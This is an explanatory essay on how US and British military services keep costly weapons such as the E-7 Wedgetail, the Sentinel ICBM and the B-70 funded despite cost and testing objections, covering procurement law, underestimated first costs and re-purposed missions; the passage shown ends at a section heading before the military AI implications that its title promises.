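# How military services and their allies keep costly weapons funded against technical objections, and what this implies for military AI

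## Who asks for a weapon, who can object and who decides

In June 2025 the US Defense Department moved to cancel the E-7 Wedgetail, a Boeing long-range radar aircraft that directs other aircraft in battle, because its price had risen from $588 million to $724 million each and officials doubted it could survive near a capable enemy. Congress voted $1.1 billion for it anyway. It also barred the Department from ending the programme, according to FlightGlobal's *US E-7 Wedgetail prototypes advance despite Pentagon opposition* (2026). A year later, after a war with Iran, the White House asked for another $1.55 billion for the aircraft, according to Military Times' *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye* (2026).

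Disputes like this one are a regular part of weapons procurement, the process by which a state decides what arms it needs, pays firms to develop them and puts them into use. In the United States, a military service, such as the Air Force or the Marine Corps, says what it wants. Firms design and build it, civilian offices in the Defense Department estimate its cost and check whether it works, and Congress approves the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Department plans to invest over $2.4 trillion in its costliest programmes and now takes more than twelve years on average to deliver a capability. In a June 2026 letter to a House subcommittee, GAO (2026) said that weapons buying has been on its High-Risk List since 1990. The list covers activities exposed to waste,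 fraud, abuse or mismanagement.

Three offices raise many of the official objections. The Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE) took its present form in 2009 but has had predecessors since the 1960s. Under the U.S. Code, its director is a principal adviser to the Secretary of Defense and must provide independent analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA*, CAPE guides the early comparison of a proposed weapon with its alternatives, makes or reviews cost estimates, and keeps the classified database of the Department's spending plans. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) oversees operational testing, in which ordinary military users try a weapon in conditions close to combat. It reports to both the Secretary and Congress. GAO works from outside the Department, using documents, questionnaires and interviews.

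None of these offices can cancel a weapon. An auditor can report problems and recommend changes, as GAO did in its 2026 assessment. It found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and it recommended a rule against the practice. The Department agreed, but it had also agreed with many of GAO's recommendations since 2022 and had not yet fully carried them out.

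### From a stated need to a budget request

A weapon starts as a requirement, a service's formal statement of what it needs to be able to do. For about two decades, a joint process reviewed the services' requirements before they went further. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, decided to end that process. A memorandum that November from the Office of the Secretary of War, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), set out its replacement. (The Department of Defense's present leaders call it the Department of War.) Each service now decides its own requirements. The joint council that used to validate them now ranks the armed forces' common problems once a year and no longer checks individual services' documents unless the law requires it.

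A new board, led jointly by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, can still single out one service's requirement for change or termination, but only "by exception". CAPE's director helps prepare the board's recommendations, and the two leaders decide. An outsider who thinks a service has asked for the wrong weapon can therefore advise at this stage, but needs both leaders' support to stop it. The old process was slow and had few defenders, but one service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) wondered whether the Department was "moving faster in the right direction". The new arrangements had formally taken effect by January 2026 (Bertuca, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*, 2026).

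Before a major programme passes certain decision points, the U.S. Code requires an independent estimate of its full life-cycle cost, covering development, purchase, construction, operation and staffing. CAPE must make or approve the estimate, and the official who decides whether the programme moves on must have "considered" it. That wording requires the official to look at the estimate but doesn't require anyone to budget for it.

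The E-7 shows how far a programme can advance before this step. It began on the fast-track pathway, and by the spring of 2026 the Air Force was putting seven aircraft on contract although it did not expect to finish its baseline cost estimate until the end of the summer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Relents, Seeks Funds for E-7 Wedgetail*. The magazine's publisher, the Air & Space Forces Association, lobbied for the aircraft, so the magazine's account of the programme's merits may be biased.

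The services' plans then go into the Department's annual budget review. CAPE analyses them, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary choose, the White House budget office makes its own changes, and the President sends a request to Congress. If an objection persuades the Secretary, he can remove the weapon from the request altogether. The first request for 2027 contained no money to buy the E-7. Congress can still fund a weapon that the Secretary has refused, and service chiefs send legislators their own lists of items that the budget left out.

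### Congress votes twice

Congress handles weapons money in two laws. The authorisation act, which the armed services committees write, sets policy and approves programmes at stated amounts. The appropriations act provides the money. For fiscal year 2026, the President signed the authorisation act on 18 December 2025 and the appropriations act on 3 February 2026, four months after the fiscal year began.

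Congress's authorisation and appropriation laws do not have to agree. For a selection of major aircraft programmes tracked by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Department requested $44.0 billion in its regular budget, and Congress authorised $45.0 billion, then appropriated $49.1 billion. The authorisation act left out a Senate proposal for extra money for the Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX, but the appropriators added money for it. Both laws exceeded the Department's request for the E-7.

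A legislator who objects to a weapon can therefore vote against funding it, which CAPE and the testers cannot do. Legislators can also use their votes to protect a weapon from objectors. Congress not only funded the E-7 but also banned its termination by law, so the Air Force had to proceed with two prototypes that its civilian leaders did not want.

Not all of the money gets this much scrutiny. In July 2025 Congress provided $156.2 billion for defence through a reconciliation law, a budget procedure it had never before used to add money for the Department. The law lacked the usual explanatory report linking each provision to a line in the accounts. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the Department's budget seemed to rely on items that were not in the law. Analysts have a harder time contesting a programme's funding when it is unclear which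 fund the money comes from.

### Development, testing and full production

Once the service's programme office has the money, it signs contracts and development begins. Objections at this stage mostly come as reports. GAO publishes yearly assessments, and the Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Department to notify Congress when a major programme's cost growth crosses set thresholds. GAO reports don't oblige anyone to act. Under Nunn-McCurdy, however, when the growth is large enough to count as a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must reassess the programme, and must then end it unless he certifies to Congress that it meets set criteria, including being essential to national security.

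U.S. law also limits production of a major weapon until it has been tested. Firms first build the weapon in small numbers, a stage called low-rate initial production. The U.S. Code's section *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major programme from going past that stage until initial operational testing "is completed". A companion section also requires realistic trials of whether the system survives attack, and a report on them, before full-scale production. Contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and tests based only on computer models do not count, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk, a legal reference site.

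The weak point is again the law's wording, which requires a weapon to complete its tests but not to do well in them. The testers report what they found, and the decision goes back to the people who have wanted the weapon for a decade. The law also doesn't cap the total number of weapons built over years of "low-rate" production. Ron Smith, a British defence economist, points out that Lockheed Martin had built 753 F-35 fighters by the end of 2021, when operational testing was still unfinished (Smith (2022), in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*).

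Some of these rules are changing. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 was meant to make the whole system faster, but *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide to the act by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that new regulations for some provisions will take two to four years or longer. The basic division of power will probably survive these changes. People with technical knowledge can advise, report and sometimes delay, but the power to cut off funding belongs to people who are responsible for much more than whether a weapon works.

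### How Britain differs

In Britain most of this argument happens inside the government. Parliament has only a limited role in budgeting, as Smith notes, so it does not normally restore the money when a minister cuts a weapon. Members of Parliament with factories in their constituencies care about weapons projects as much as their American counterparts do, but they have far fewer opportunities to intervene. The Treasury is the main outside check on the Ministry of Defence. Within the ministry, an Investment Approvals Committee decides whether projects proceed, and the National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee review them afterwards. These checks worked slowly on an upgrade of the Warrior infantry fighting vehicle. In 2016 and again in 2018, the approvals committee asked for a clear statement of the project's value for money to accompany the request to start manufacture,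 but that request was repeatedly delayed. In 2019 the ministry's accounting officer, the official answerable to Parliament for its spending, told the Public Accounts Committee that it was too early to reach a conclusion but that the upgrade still looked like the best value available. In October 2020 a government projects authority advised that a proper assessment was still impossible. The government cancelled the upgrade in March 2021, by which time the project team expected to have spent over £580 million.

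### When an objection counts as overridden

From here on, a technical objection means a recorded claim by analysts, testers or scientists that a system will not work as promised, will cost more than its sponsors say, or is a worse way to do the job than some alternative. When a weapon goes ahead despite such an objection, the experts were not necessarily ignored. Sponsors may have answered the objection by fixing the fault or showing that the analysis was mistaken. They may also have outweighed it by granting the point and openly giving another reason to go on, such as a gap in defences that nothing else can fill in time. An objection was overridden only if it neither changed the decision nor received an answer on its merits.

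A case must meet three tests to count as an override. First, someone must have recorded the objection at the time, because after a failure officials often remember having had clearer doubts than they did. Second, the funding must have continued without an answer to the objection. Third, there should be later evidence on who was right, because an overridden expert may have been wrong.

The E-7 is a decent test case. The objection to it was on record, with numbers. The Department had claimed that satellites would do the job better, and that claim was answered, since satellites cannot yet track moving aircraft well enough to take over. Even the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, who had defended the shift to space, said in April 2026 that the technology worked but that providing it affordably remained a hurdle. The objection about survival in combat is less settled. In March 2026 an Iranian missile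 destroyed one of the older E-3 radar aircraft that the E-7 would replace, but the E-3 was on the ground at a base in Saudi Arabia, so its loss is little evidence of how an E-7 would fare in the air. The objection about price was not answered. The House Appropriations Committee backed the new money and in the same report told the Air Force to come back with the quantity, schedule and funding it would need. The committee did explain why it backed the E-7, which was that the E-3 is retiring and the war had shown the need for a successor, so on balance the objection was outweighed rather than overridden.

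### Rival explanations

There are at least five explanations for why weapons keep their funding despite objections. They overlap, so a single case will usually fit several, and they are most useful where their predictions differ.

The best-known account is the "iron triangle", which the budget analyst Gordon Adams described in 1981. Its corners are the service that wants the weapon, the contractor that builds it and the legislators who fund it and whose districts get the work. Each supplies what the others need, and outsiders, including the Secretary of Defense, struggle to influence them. Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts a stable alliance in which the same three parties support programme after programme, and a weapon is cancelled only when one of them withdraws its support. The E-7 fits about half of this prediction. Tom Cole, the congressman who pressed Hegseth on the aircraft,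 represents the Oklahoma district that is home to most of the E-3 fleet. But the Air Force's own secretary appeared to side with Hegseth, and retired generals were the ones who pleaded for the E-7, in a letter that the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) helped to organise.

Graham Allison's account of bureaucratic politics, from his 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, does not assume a standing alliance. Officials take the position that suits the office they hold, then bargain, and the result may be something none of them wanted. On this view, officials who change jobs should change their minds, and decisions should often look like odd compromises. Congress's order to complete two E-7 prototypes and produce a plan for more looks like such a compromise, since the Air Force had once planned a fleet of 26 and the Department had wanted none. Meink replied that delivering a plan "does not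 mean we're going to put it in the budget".

Eugene Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky, political scientists who study the defence industry, doubt that there is a unified military-industrial complex. They see firms, services and legislators with competing interests, whose balance shifts from one weapon to the next. McKinney, Gholz and Sapolsky (1994) made an early version of the argument in *Acquisition Reform*, a review of four decades of official reform studies. They observed that Congress has resisted attempts to centralise weapons buying because a scattered system gives each representative more points at which to influence a programme. If they are right, services and contractors should fight each other as well as the analysts, and the same actor should win one year and lose the next. In June 2026 the White House proposed to pay for part of the E-7 with $651 million from the Navy's radar aircraft,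 the E-2D Hawkeye, which Northrop Grumman builds. A unified complex would have had little reason to set the two programmes against each other. The House committee kept the E-7 and gave the Navy its money back.

Smith's explanation starts with what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and wants something different. A government relies on its defence department, which relies in turn on a firm, and at each link the party that pays knows less than the party that asks for the money. The department is itself a collection of what Smith calls "warring tribes". Even so, everyone involved can favour optimistic estimates without conspiring, because the minister wants an announcement, the military wants the weapon and the firm wants the contract, and most of them will have moved to other posts before the estimate proves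 wrong. If Smith is right, uncertain and complex programmes should run into difficulty even where legislators have little say over the budget. Britain's record of late and costly programmes is decent evidence for this, as is Smith's comparison with civilian projects such as Berlin's airport, which opened ten years late and cost at least two and a half times its original budget. He also reports that smaller and simpler military contracts fail less often, though he adds that their failures may just get less publicity.

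The remaining explanation is that the country needs the weapon. Analysts can misjudge wars, and cost is only one measure of a weapon's worth. Smith cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who argued in 1985 that civilian standards of efficiency miss much of the point because the outputs that count in war differ greatly from those that count in peacetime. If strategic need drives decisions, funding should rise and fall with the threat, and the objectors should turn out to be wrong fairly often. The timing of the E-7's rescue is mixed evidence for this explanation. The Defense Department reversed its position only in the spring of 2026. Military Times credits the war with Iran, while Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the reason unclear. But Congress had voted $1.1 billion for the E-7 more than seven weeks before the missile hit the E-3 in Saudi Arabia.

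## Low first estimates and the rising cost of stopping

A weapon is easiest to stop before anyone has spent much money on it. At that stage its price is only an estimate, and the people producing the estimate usually want the weapon. Winning approval with an estimate that is too low is called buy-in. Spinney (1990), writing as an analyst inside the Pentagon, called it front loading and compared it to bait-and-switch selling.

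Buy-in, the practice of winning approval with a low estimate, depends on a shortage of money. Several programmes compete for a budget that can't fund them all, so a sponsor who gives a realistic price may lose to one who gives a lower figure. The true cost emerges over the following years, as engineers discover what the weapon needs. By then the government has spent a good part of the development money, and the sponsor no longer has to show that the weapon was the best buy, only that finishing it costs less than starting again with something else.

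*Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2022), a study from the federally funded Institute for Defense Analyses, traces where the competition for funding happens. David McNicol had earlier overseen reviews of the services' cost estimates for the Secretary of Defense. A major programme gets approval for full development at a decision called Milestone B, which also sets its baseline, the official cost and schedule used to measure later growth. Officials review programmes one at a time, with no cap on the total cost of what they approve in a year. Afterwards, each service has to fit its programmes within a spending limit.

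A programme manager may therefore realise, or be told by superiors, a year or so before the milestone that the programme won't get funded at a realistic price. Changing the assumptions behind the cost estimate is then much easier than reducing what the weapon can do, which would take a cumbersome bureaucratic process. The manager can count the same savings twice, or assume larger yearly orders than future budgets are likely to pay for. Other options are to assume less testing or to underestimate an aircraft's weight, which analysts use to predict its cost. These changes lower the estimate without making the weapon cheaper, and outsiders find the assumptions hard to attack because each one is a judgement about the future.

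Spinney thought the whole defence budget worked this way. The Department's five-year plans assumed that total spending would grow faster than before, that the cost of running the forces would grow slowly, and that weapons would get cheaper as factories sped up, so the plans always showed room for more programmes in their later years. The April 1989 plan projected that the budget would rise from $295 billion in 1990 to $369 billion in 1994. In January 1990, President Bush announced cuts of $167 billion to the plan, which lowered the 1994 figure to $308 billion. Spinney reckoned Congress would have voted about that much anyway. When the expected money did not arrive, the services stretched production over more years, and the price of each weapon rose again.

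Programmes still have an incentive to claim money early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) criticises a budget process that makes programmes secure long-term funding before the Department knows what the military needs.

### A worked example

Analysts usually measure cost growth by unit cost, which spreads the cost of development over the weapons bought:

unit cost = (development cost + procurement cost) ÷ number of units bought

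Suppose a service promises sixty units of a new weapon for $10 billion in development plus $0.5 billion per unit. An existing alternative would do the job for $42 billion. The new weapon will actually cost $20 billion to develop and $0.6 billion per unit.

| | Development | Sixty units | Total | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weapon, as promised | $10bn | $30bn | $40bn | $0.67bn |
| New weapon, in truth | $20bn | $36bn | $56bn | $0.93bn |
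| Existing alternative | | | $42bn | $0.70bn |

The promised figures make the new weapon look $2 billion cheaper than the alternative, when it is really $14 billion more expensive. Suppose the truth comes out only after the government has spent the $20 billion on development, which it can't recover. Finishing costs another $36 billion and switching costs $42 billion, so a Secretary of Defense who cares only about saving money should finish. The country then pays $56 billion in total for a job it could have had done for $42 billion.

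The new weapon now looks cheap to the Secretary in the example because he or she correctly ignores the money already spent. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on because they have already spent so much.

Whether switching saves money depends on when the government discovers the true cost. When the original $10 billion for development runs out, finishing would still cost $46 billion, so switching would save $4 billion. Switching saves money until the government has spent $14 billion, so the sponsor only needs to hide the true cost until then. Concurrency, the practice of producing a weapon while still developing and testing it, brings that point closer because the government spends the money earlier.

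The example also assumes that the second estimate is right. If the units turn out to cost more than $0.7 billion each, finishing was the wrong choice, and an office that got the first estimate badly wrong is not a reliable source for the second. But the alternative's factory may have closed since then, and cancelling contracts usually costs money, both of which favour carrying on.

### Deliberate understatement and honest optimism

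An overrun doesn't prove that anyone lied. Nobody can be sure what a weapon will cost before anyone has built it, and competition for money favors low estimates. If ten sponsors make honest estimates, some too high and some too low, the budget will tend to go to those whose estimates were too low, and their projects would then overrun on average.

Smith offers a further explanation that economists call motivated belief. People whose promotion depends on this project being different from the last one have a reason to believe it will be, and that belief affects what evidence they gather and what they remember of earlier projects. Optimism also postpones arguments. If one group wants an armoured vehicle light enough to transport by air and another wants it heavily protected, each can support a project that promises both.

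The best evidence of deliberate understatement would be documents showing that the sponsor held back a higher estimate, or that assumptions changed right after someone worked out what price would win. A firm that accepts a fixed price is probably sincere about its estimate, unless it expects to renegotiate later. Statistics are less useful. If overruns are larger among programmes approved when money is tight, technical surprise can't be the whole explanation, since engineering is no harder in a lean year. But a tight budget gives people a reason to deceive themselves as well as others, so the pattern alone can't show whether the understatement was deliberate.

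McNicol describes a third possibility, in which senior officials see that a cost baseline is too low and accept it anyway. When budgets are tight, their other options are to delay some programmes, cancel others or settle for weaker weapons, and he thinks it may sometimes be reasonable to start a few programmes on extremely optimistic figures.

### What the measurements show

McNicol looked for the budget pattern in 156 completed American programmes that passed Milestone B, or its earlier equivalent, between fiscal years 1965 and 2009. He compared each programme's final unit cost with its baseline, after adjusting for inflation and changes in the number bought. In the first of two budget cycles, unit cost grew by an average of 46 per cent for programmes approved when money was tight and 18 per cent for those approved when it was plentiful. In the second, the averages were 37 and 2 per cent.

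The 2 per cent figure is the most informative of these. Programmes approved in good years went through the same kind of estimating and the same reviews as the others, yet on average their costs were close to the estimates. The Department can evidently forecast weapons costs fairly well when sponsors have less reason to give low estimates.

The effect is weaker when McNicol's regression controls for changes in policy and each programme's priority and duration. With these controls, programmes approved in a loose budget had about 23 percentage points less cost growth, and high-priority programmes had about 16 points less. Both results had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the model explained only a quarter of the variation between programmes. Budget climate probably matters, but it is a poor predictor of any single weapon's cost growth.

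McNicol (2017), in *Post-Milestone B Funding Climate and Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, found that among programmes approved when budgets were tight, unit cost grew significantly more in those that lasted into a period of ample funding than in those that didn't. This would fit buy-in if managers used the extra money to fix problems that the low baseline had hidden, but they may equally have used it to add capabilities that weren't in the original plan.

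When budgets were tight, McNicol attributes about 55 per cent of cost growth to unrealistic baselines, a little over a third to later changes in what the weapon had to do, and about a tenth to poor execution. These figures come from a database that he calls unpublished and obscure. Some unrealistic baselines came from policies that senior officials had imposed, such as an unsuitable type of contract, rather than from competition for money. Such policies were largely responsible for the cost growth in 14 of 55 programmes whose unit cost grew by at least half.

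Joseph Bolten and colleagues at RAND, a policy institute, put less of the blame on estimating. In a 2008 study of 35 programmes, they traced more than two-thirds of total cost growth to government decisions, including changes in the number of weapons bought. McNicol's method excludes those changes, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Decades of reform have not made a measurable difference since the first round. One RAND team concluded in 1979 that the reforms of Deputy Secretary David Packard, introduced a decade earlier, had reduced cost growth, and another argued in 1993 that a change in how long programmes lasted explained the drop. McNicol's results support the first team, but he found no significant difference among the five policy periods that followed 1969. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, cited McNicol's work when he told Congress that "no single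 reform or even package of reforms" would dramatically change the outcome, according to the Lexington Institute's *Does IDA Study Prove That AT&L Is Unnecessary?*

Independent estimates should catch buy-in but seldom did. McNicol reports on 25 programmes, approved between 1985 and 1998, for which researchers could find both the service's estimate and the independent one. Cost came up in only eight of the reviews. The deciding official accepted the service's estimate in five of those eight, and changed the programme or its budget in at most three. Since 2018 the services have made most Milestone B decisions. Outside estimates still sometimes prevail. The Air Force and the Secretary's office disagreed by $1.9 billion about the production cost of a new nuclear cruise missile, and GAO reported in July 2026 that programme officials now accept the higher figure as a basis for the 2027 budget.

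GAO's 2026 assessment found that costs were still rising. Of 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 reported increases since the previous assessment, totalling $122 billion, while 16 reported decreases totalling $47 billion. Not all of the increases were overruns. Among programmes still in development or early production, one of the largest increases came from a plan to buy more Ford-class aircraft carriers.

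The assessment also shows that past spending doesn't always save a weapon. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut a planned class of twenty frigates to two. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after thirteen years and more than $7 billion. In McNicol's longer record, nearly a fifth of the programmes that passed Milestone B ended before production. A sponsor who buys in therefore takes a risk. Spinney argued that sponsors reduce this risk through political engineering, spreading the contracts over many electoral districts.

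### The Nunn-McCurdy law

The Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Department to report to Congress any large increase in a programme's unit cost. An increase is a significant breach if it is at least 30 per cent above the original baseline or 15 per cent above the current one, and a critical breach if it is at least 50 per cent above the original baseline or 25 per cent above the current one.

A programme can continue after a critical breach if it is certified on five points. It must be essential to national security, and no acceptable alternative may cost less. CAPE must judge the new cost estimate reasonable. The programme must matter more than whatever loses funding to pay for it, and its managers must be able to control its costs from then on.

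In the invented example, unit cost rises by 40 per cent, from $0.67 billion to $0.93 billion. If the baseline has never changed, that is a critical breach, because it exceeds 25 per cent of the current baseline. If the service had revised the baseline to $0.8 billion, growth would be 17 per cent against the current baseline and 40 per cent against the original, below the critical thresholds of 25 and 50 per cent. The service would still have to report a breach, but the Secretary wouldn't have to certify anything.

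Even a critical breach may not stop the weapon. If the Secretary compares only the money still to be spent, he can truthfully certify that no alternative costs less, since finishing the weapon would cost $36 billion and the alternative would cost $42 billion. Certification works best as a check when the breach comes early, before past spending has made the weapon cheaper to finish than to replace.

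The law can also penalise the government for buying fewer weapons. If the government responded to the higher price by ordering only forty units, it would pay $20 billion for development and $24 billion for production. Unit cost would reach $1.1 billion, 65 per cent above the original promise, although no weapon had become harder to build. McNicol points out that the Nunn-McCurdy figures, unlike his own, are not adjusted for quantity.

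### Sentinel

The largest recent case is the LGM-35A Sentinel, a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service more than fifty years ago. According to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), the first estimate was about $77.7 billion. When the Pentagon declared a critical cost breach in January 2024, the programme was on course to cost about $160 billion. That July the Pentagon estimated that a restructured version would cost $140.9 billion. The programme covers 659 missiles, including 25 for development, so on these figures the cost per missile rose 81 per cent, from about $118 million to $214 million.

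Most of the increase came from the ground works. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but its analysts later found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. The Air Force now plans to build 450 new silos, up to 120 of them on land it would have to acquire (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Expecting to reuse the old silos was the kind of hopeful assumption McNicol describes, but the Air Force may well have believed it. Sentinel also doesn't fit the theory of buy-in well. McNicol found that high-priority programmes tend to have less cost growth, presumably because they don't need a low price to get funded, and the Department gives few programmes a higher priority than its nuclear missiles.

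The Department accepted that the cost had risen, but in July 2024 it decided that replacing the Minuteman III was too critical to national security to cancel. It revoked the Milestone B approval of 2020 and told the Air Force to restructure the programme. Past spending can't have counted for much in the decision to continue, because the programme was less than four years into full development and most of its $140.9 billion was still unspent.

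The argument over alternatives is less settled. Some arms-control analysts have proposed keeping the Minuteman III longer, to put off most of the cost and leave time to decide how many land-based missiles the country needs. The Air Force answers that the missiles are well past their intended life and the silos are too degraded to refurbish. But Sentinel's delays mean that the Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050 anyway, fourteen years longer than planned, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). The Air Force may end up doing much of what the analysts proposed while also paying for Sentinel. That weakens its claim that the old missile couldn't last, though it doesn't show that extension would be cheap or safe. GAO warned that parts for the annual test flights may run short, and that the Air Force had no full plan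 for managing the risks of the changeover.

In October 2026 Sentinel still has no settled price. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators that a new estimate would be complete by the summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. The estimate was still not ready when Aviation Week published *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. In *Delivering deterrence* (2026), the U.S. Air Force expects a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year and a first working capability in the early 2030s. GAO judged in July that, until that decision, nobody could tell whether the 2024 estimates were reliable.

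*Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the programme stacked an inert missile upright in September and is on track for a first flight in 2027. This date isn't comparable with the earlier one of March 2028, because the programme has changed what it counts as a first flight. GAO explains that the first five missiles will now take off from a pad above ground. The first launch from a silo, which used to count as the first flight, has moved to the spring of 2030. GAO also found that only about 18 per cent of the software code was complete, and that several parts of the missile had shown problems in ground tests. Officials have blamed the overrun on the infrastructure and not on the missile, but the missile may yet add to it.

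The new Milestone B decision will bring a new cost baseline. Nunn-McCurdy calculations will measure later growth from that baseline, so they will exclude the increase since 2020.

### Britain's aircraft carriers

Contracts can make a weapon expensive to stop even if the original estimate was honest. In 2010 a new British government reviewed two aircraft carriers that its predecessor had ordered two years earlier, and it went on to build both. The prime minister, David Cameron, told the House of Commons that October that cancelling the second ship would cost more than building it. Part of the reason was a 2009 agreement that guaranteed the shipbuilder a minimum amount of work for fifteen years. If the government had cancelled a ship, it would have owed compensation and would still have had to find work for the yards. But Cameron's comparison left out the money that cancellation would have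 saved on crew, aircraft and decades of maintenance.

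## Changing the stated purpose of a system

Past spending protects a weapon only while the weapon has a purpose. If analysts show that the purpose isn't worth pursuing, or that something cheaper can serve it, the weapon's sponsors can propose another purpose for it. Most technical objections apply to a single purpose, so the objectors then have to start again. For example, an analyst might show that a bomber would add little to a missile attack, and the sponsors might respond that it could hunt for targets the missiles missed. Assessing that claim takes a separate study, often with classified data that the sponsors hold.

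Many American scientists opposed Sentinel, a system for shooting down Chinese missiles aimed at American cities. On 14 March 1969, President Richard Nixon proposed using much the same equipment mainly to protect American missiles from a Soviet attack. Six days later, the Federation of American Scientists (1969) issued a new statement of opposition. Its newsletter also carried a short background paper on the new purpose, but the Federation had not released that paper to the public.

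### What supplies the new purposes

A service that is attached to a kind of weapon has a strong reason to look for new purposes for it. The army airmen of the 1930s, whose service later became the US Air Force, built their hopes around the big bomber. Three decades later, after intercontinental missiles had transformed warfare, many Air Force leaders still thought the manned bomber vital, according to an official Air Force history, *The Quest for an Advanced Manned Strategic Bomber* (Nalty, 1966). General Curtis LeMay, retiring as the Air Force's Chief of Staff in 1965, said that the country would probably lose if it had to fight without a new manned bomber. He cared more about having a bomber than about any one model. He had fought for years for the B-70, a very fast, high-flying design, but by 1964 he was telling Congress that the programme was dead and was backing a slower, low-flying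 aircraft.

A service that writes its own requirements can turn such a preference into an official need. LeMay set the B-70's requirement in 1954, when he commanded the bomber force, and he was still defending it to Congress nine years later. Air Force instructions normally barred any mention of the service's Weapons Board's activities to other government agencies or private firms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Makes Up Its Mind*. Since the reform of 2025, the American services have again had more freedom to write their own requirements.

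Estimates of the enemy's strength can also create a need for a weapon, and few people can check them. In the mid-1950s American officials believed that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in bombers. Secret photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that the United States had a large lead, and in January 1961 President Eisenhower called the "bomber gap" a fiction. *A Case Study of Manned Strategic Bomber Acquisition* (Beatovich, 1990), a thesis by an Air Force captain, reports that the Soviet Union showed off new bombers at an air show that July, and that Congress voted extra money for American ones.

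### The B-70

LeMay wanted an aircraft that could fly as far as the B-52, the main American bomber, and as fast as the supersonic B-58. North American Aviation won the contest in December 1957 with a design that would cruise at three times the speed of sound above 70,000 feet. The Air Force hoped to buy 250 at an average of $24.5 million each, more than three times the price of a B-52.

In December 1959 the Eisenhower administration cut the B-70 programme back to two prototypes. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that some of the metals and components were still at the research stage. He also questioned whether spending $5.5 billion on the bomber would add anything more than variety, since it would arrive in 1965, at about the same time as three types of long-range missile. Beatovich points out that Soviet air defences, which some later writers blamed for the B-70's troubles,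 can't explain this first cut. It came five months before a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near the height at which the B-70 would fly.

Air Force leaders answered that a crew could do things a missile couldn't, such as turn back after launch or look for targets whose position nobody knew in advance. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the B-52 and B-58 would be obsolete by 1967. Supporters also argued that the Soviet Union would have to spend $40 billion on air defences to counter a $10 billion fleet.

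The 1960 election briefly revived the programme. A week before the vote, Gates released $155 million in congressional funding for the B-70 that he had withheld. John F. Kennedy also endorsed the aircraft while campaigning in California, where North American had its factory. After Kennedy took office, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, came to much the same view as Gates.

McNamara (1962) set out his reasons in a confidential statement to members of Congress. The B-70 could attack only targets that planners had chosen before take-off, and missiles could attack those too. On its airfield, it would be easier to destroy than a missile in a silo or a submarine. Ground radar could detect it in flight from about 250 nautical miles away, and if it flew low to avoid radar, it would go little faster than a B-52.

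By then the Air Force had changed what the aircraft was for. In the summer and autumn of 1961, Nalty writes, it revised the B-70 to meet the objections of two successive Secretaries of Defense. It called the new version the RS-70, for reconnaissance-strike. The aircraft would fly over the Soviet Union during or after a missile exchange, find the targets that had survived, and attack them with its own missiles. *B 70 Weapon System* (1959), a statement of the case for the bomber, had already mentioned armed reconnaissance and damage assessment, but now these missions were the main reason to buy it.

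McNamara's staff had to do new calculations. The RS-70's radar would have to scan a strip of ground perhaps 50 miles wide while the aircraft flew at 2,000 miles an hour, covering 100,000 square miles an hour. At a resolution of 50 feet, the equipment and crew would have to examine about 300,000 blocks of ground every second, and the picture would still be too coarse to identify a mobile missile. McNamara said that nobody yet knew how to specify such a system, let alone build one.

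McNamara conceded that if the RS-70 worked, it would destroy significantly more of the Soviet Union's protected missile sites. He put the cost of about 150 aircraft at more than $10 billion, though, and thought a transmitter on each American missile could do the same work for a small fraction of that. The transmitter would report whether the missile was on course, so that commanders could send another if it wasn't. But it would not help against mobile targets, and McNamara was also counting on Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile that the government cancelled within a year.

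The new purpose won the aircraft support it had previously lacked. McNamara told Congress that the Joint Chiefs as a body had never supported the B-70. But in September 1962 they recommended enough money to show whether the RS-70 was feasible, and in November they asked for at least five experimental aircraft, although their new chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, disagreed. A committee of the Air Force's scientific advisers also favoured development, but a minority doubted that the system would perform as the Air Force wanted.

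### Whether Congress could "direct" the spending

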